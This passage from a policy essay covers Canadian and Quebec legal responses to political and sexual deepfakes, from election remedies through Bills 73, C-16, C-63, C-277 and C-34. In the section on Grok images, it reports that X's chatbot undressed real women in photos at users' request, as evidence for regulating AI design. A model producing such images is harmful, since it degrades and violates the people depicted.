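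He could also complain to the Commissioner of Canada Elections that someone has broken the new rule in C-25. The commissioner can ask a court for an injunction during a campaign, but would face the same problems of time and proof. Punishment comes much later. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The US communications regulator fined the consultant behind the calls, Steve Kramer, $6 million that September, and a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025. A large fine may deter other consultants, who have names and businesses to protect, but it would not deter someone posting anonymously from abroad.

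After the vote, Caron can sue for defamation and for the misuse of his image. He has a good claim and may eventually win damages, but not the seat. A court can annul an election for fraud or illegal practices that affected the result. If he lost by 900 votes, he would have to prove that the video made that difference, and it is hard to imagine how he could.

### Sexual deepfakes and the Grok images

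Caron would have had a faster legal route if the video had shown him naked. On 28 November 2024, the Cabinet du ministre de la Justice et procureur général du Québec announced that Quebec's National Assembly had unanimously adopted Bill 73, on intimate images shared without consent, that day. Fasken's *Bill 73* (2025) dates the act to 4 December. The law lets a victim apply for an urgent order that anyone who has the image stop sharing it, destroy it or remove it from search results. It also covers altered images. Five months earlier, neither Quebec nor Canada had legislation specifically on deepfakes, according to Langlois' *Legal framework for artificial intelligence*.

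The law can be fast because the judge does not have to decide whether the image is real. Sharing an intimate image without consent is equally wrongful whether it is genuine or fake. But a judge would have to decide whether the video about federal jobs is authentic, because voters ought to see a genuine recording of that promise. Intimate images also rarely contribute to public debate, so an order to remove one is much easier to justify as a limit on expression.

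Criminal law was slower to adapt. According to McGill University's *Rise of AI deepfakes fuels urgent call for stronger protections* (2026), court rulings had exposed gaps that let perpetrators avoid conviction despite clear harm to victims. In December 2025 the federal government introduced Bill C-16, the Protecting Victims Act, which would extend the offence of sharing intimate images to sexual deepfakes.

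Weeks later, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Many of the resulting images showed them in bikinis or transparent underwear. Such pictures are plainly degrading, but a definition based on nudity does not clearly cover them. The bill also dealt mainly with individuals rather than platforms. That January, a lawyer criticised this omission in The Wire Report's *Bill C-16 won’t hold platforms accountable for online harms, lawyer says* (2026). Ottawa was still silent about the images on X at the time.

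MPs later adopted amendments to C-16 from Andrew Lawton, a Conservative from the London, Ontario, area. The amendments extend the bill to nearly nude deepfakes and would require platforms to remove illegal images within 48 hours, according to Ground News' *Why London-Area MP Andrew Lawton Pushed AI Deepfake Amendments*. The bill had not become law by the end of May 2026.

A removal deadline suits a social network that stores what its users upload, but X's own system made the pictures, so the company could hardly claim to be only their host. A deadline also applies only after someone has made and seen the image. Building a system that refuses to undress real people is more effective, and X did restrict Grok in mid-January, after regulators in several countries had reacted. A duty to assess risks would have required the company to consider such a safeguard before it released the feature. A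 developer could easily foresee that users would ask a chatbot to undress someone, so the Grok case is strong evidence for regulating the system as well as the individual image.

Such a duty needs an authority that can enforce it. In January 2026, the federal privacy commissioner widened an existing investigation of X to include Grok, and issued findings in June. Under the privacy law that applied, the commissioner can recommend changes and take a company to the Federal Court, but cannot fine it or issue a binding order.

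*Quebec Regulators Can Now Order Deepfake Ads Offline* (Melnitzer, 2026) describes a new law that lets the province's consumer and financial regulators order fraudulent advertisements, including deepfakes, taken offline without going to court. The orders can also bind businesses that host or pass along the content. Thomas Chagnon, a lawyer quoted in the article, points out that such powers usually belong to courts. These powers are easier to accept for an advertisement in which a fake hockey player sells cryptocurrency, because commercial speech has weaker protection and the fraud is usually obvious. If an agency had the same power over Caron's video, government employees would be deciding what a candidate had said in the middle of a campaign.

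### Duties on platforms and chatbots

Bill C-63 was the first federal bill to impose a general duty on platforms. The Gouvernement du Canada (2024) introduced it on 26 February 2024 as a baseline standard for online safety. Social networks would have had to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter seven kinds of harmful content, including incitement to violence, hatred and material that bullies children. They would have had 24 hours to block two of the seven, namely content that sexually victimises a child and intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. A new Digital Safety Commission would have enforced these duties.

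Disinformation was not among the seven kinds of harmful content that C-63 covered, so the bill would not have helped Caron. The omission made the bill easier to defend under the Charter. The bill also did not require platforms to take measures that unreasonably restrict expression, which partly addresses the worry that platforms would remove too much.

Like Trudel's proposal, C-63 would have regulated how a service operates and given the work to a specialised public body. But its drafters began with a list of harmful content, whereas Trudel begins with the business of processing data to capture attention. A recommendation system that floods people with lawful but misleading videos would raise his concern about freedom of attention but would not necessarily breach C-63. Laidlaw, whose position is between the two, thinks design and transparency duties may be justifiable even where the speech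 is lawful.

Other parts of the bill did it a good deal of harm. They would have amended the Criminal Code and the Canadian Human Rights Act, as Benmoussa, Chénier and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projet de loi C-63*, written for the Library of Parliament. Critics focused on a possible life sentence for crimes motivated by hatred and on a new complaints procedure for online hate speech. The government said in December 2024 that it would split the bill, but C-63 died when the session ended a month later.

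In May 2026 the Liberal MP Michael Coteau introduced a private member's bill that deals only with deepfakes. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-277* (2026) would regulate their use online, increase transparency and protect individuals from significant harm. Gautrais and colleagues generally prefer laws that do not name a technology, and deepfakes show why. A clumsy edit made with ordinary software can ruin someone's reputation as thoroughly as an AI-generated video can, and the victim should not have to prove which tool the forger used.

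The government returned to platform regulation in June 2026 with Bill C-34, which covers chatbots as well as social media. This improves on C-63, since a law limited to social networks would not cover a chatbot that produces harmful material in a private conversation. Most public attention went to the bill's ban on social media for young people. Legal experts said the bill left many questions unanswered, according to Droit-inc's *L’interdiction des médias sociaux aux jeunes est-elle constitutionnelle?* (2026).

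The ban's main constitutional weakness is that it limits young people's freedom of expression, so the government must show that milder measures would not be enough. Michael Geist notes that the Heritage committee supported a ban on targeted advertising to children but not a social media ban, while the government did the reverse. The committee's option is closer to Trudel's thinking because it restricts what companies do with data without limiting teenagers' speech.

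Geist also objects that the government wants a Digital Safety Commission before it has worked out what the commission will do. Gautrais and colleagues made much the same complaint about the AI part of Bill C-27. Parliament has to delegate some decisions so that a regulator can keep up with new products. It could not, for example, have written a rule about Grok's image editing in 2024. But elected legislators should decide for themselves which lawful content a platform must make less visible, because that choice directly affects political speech.
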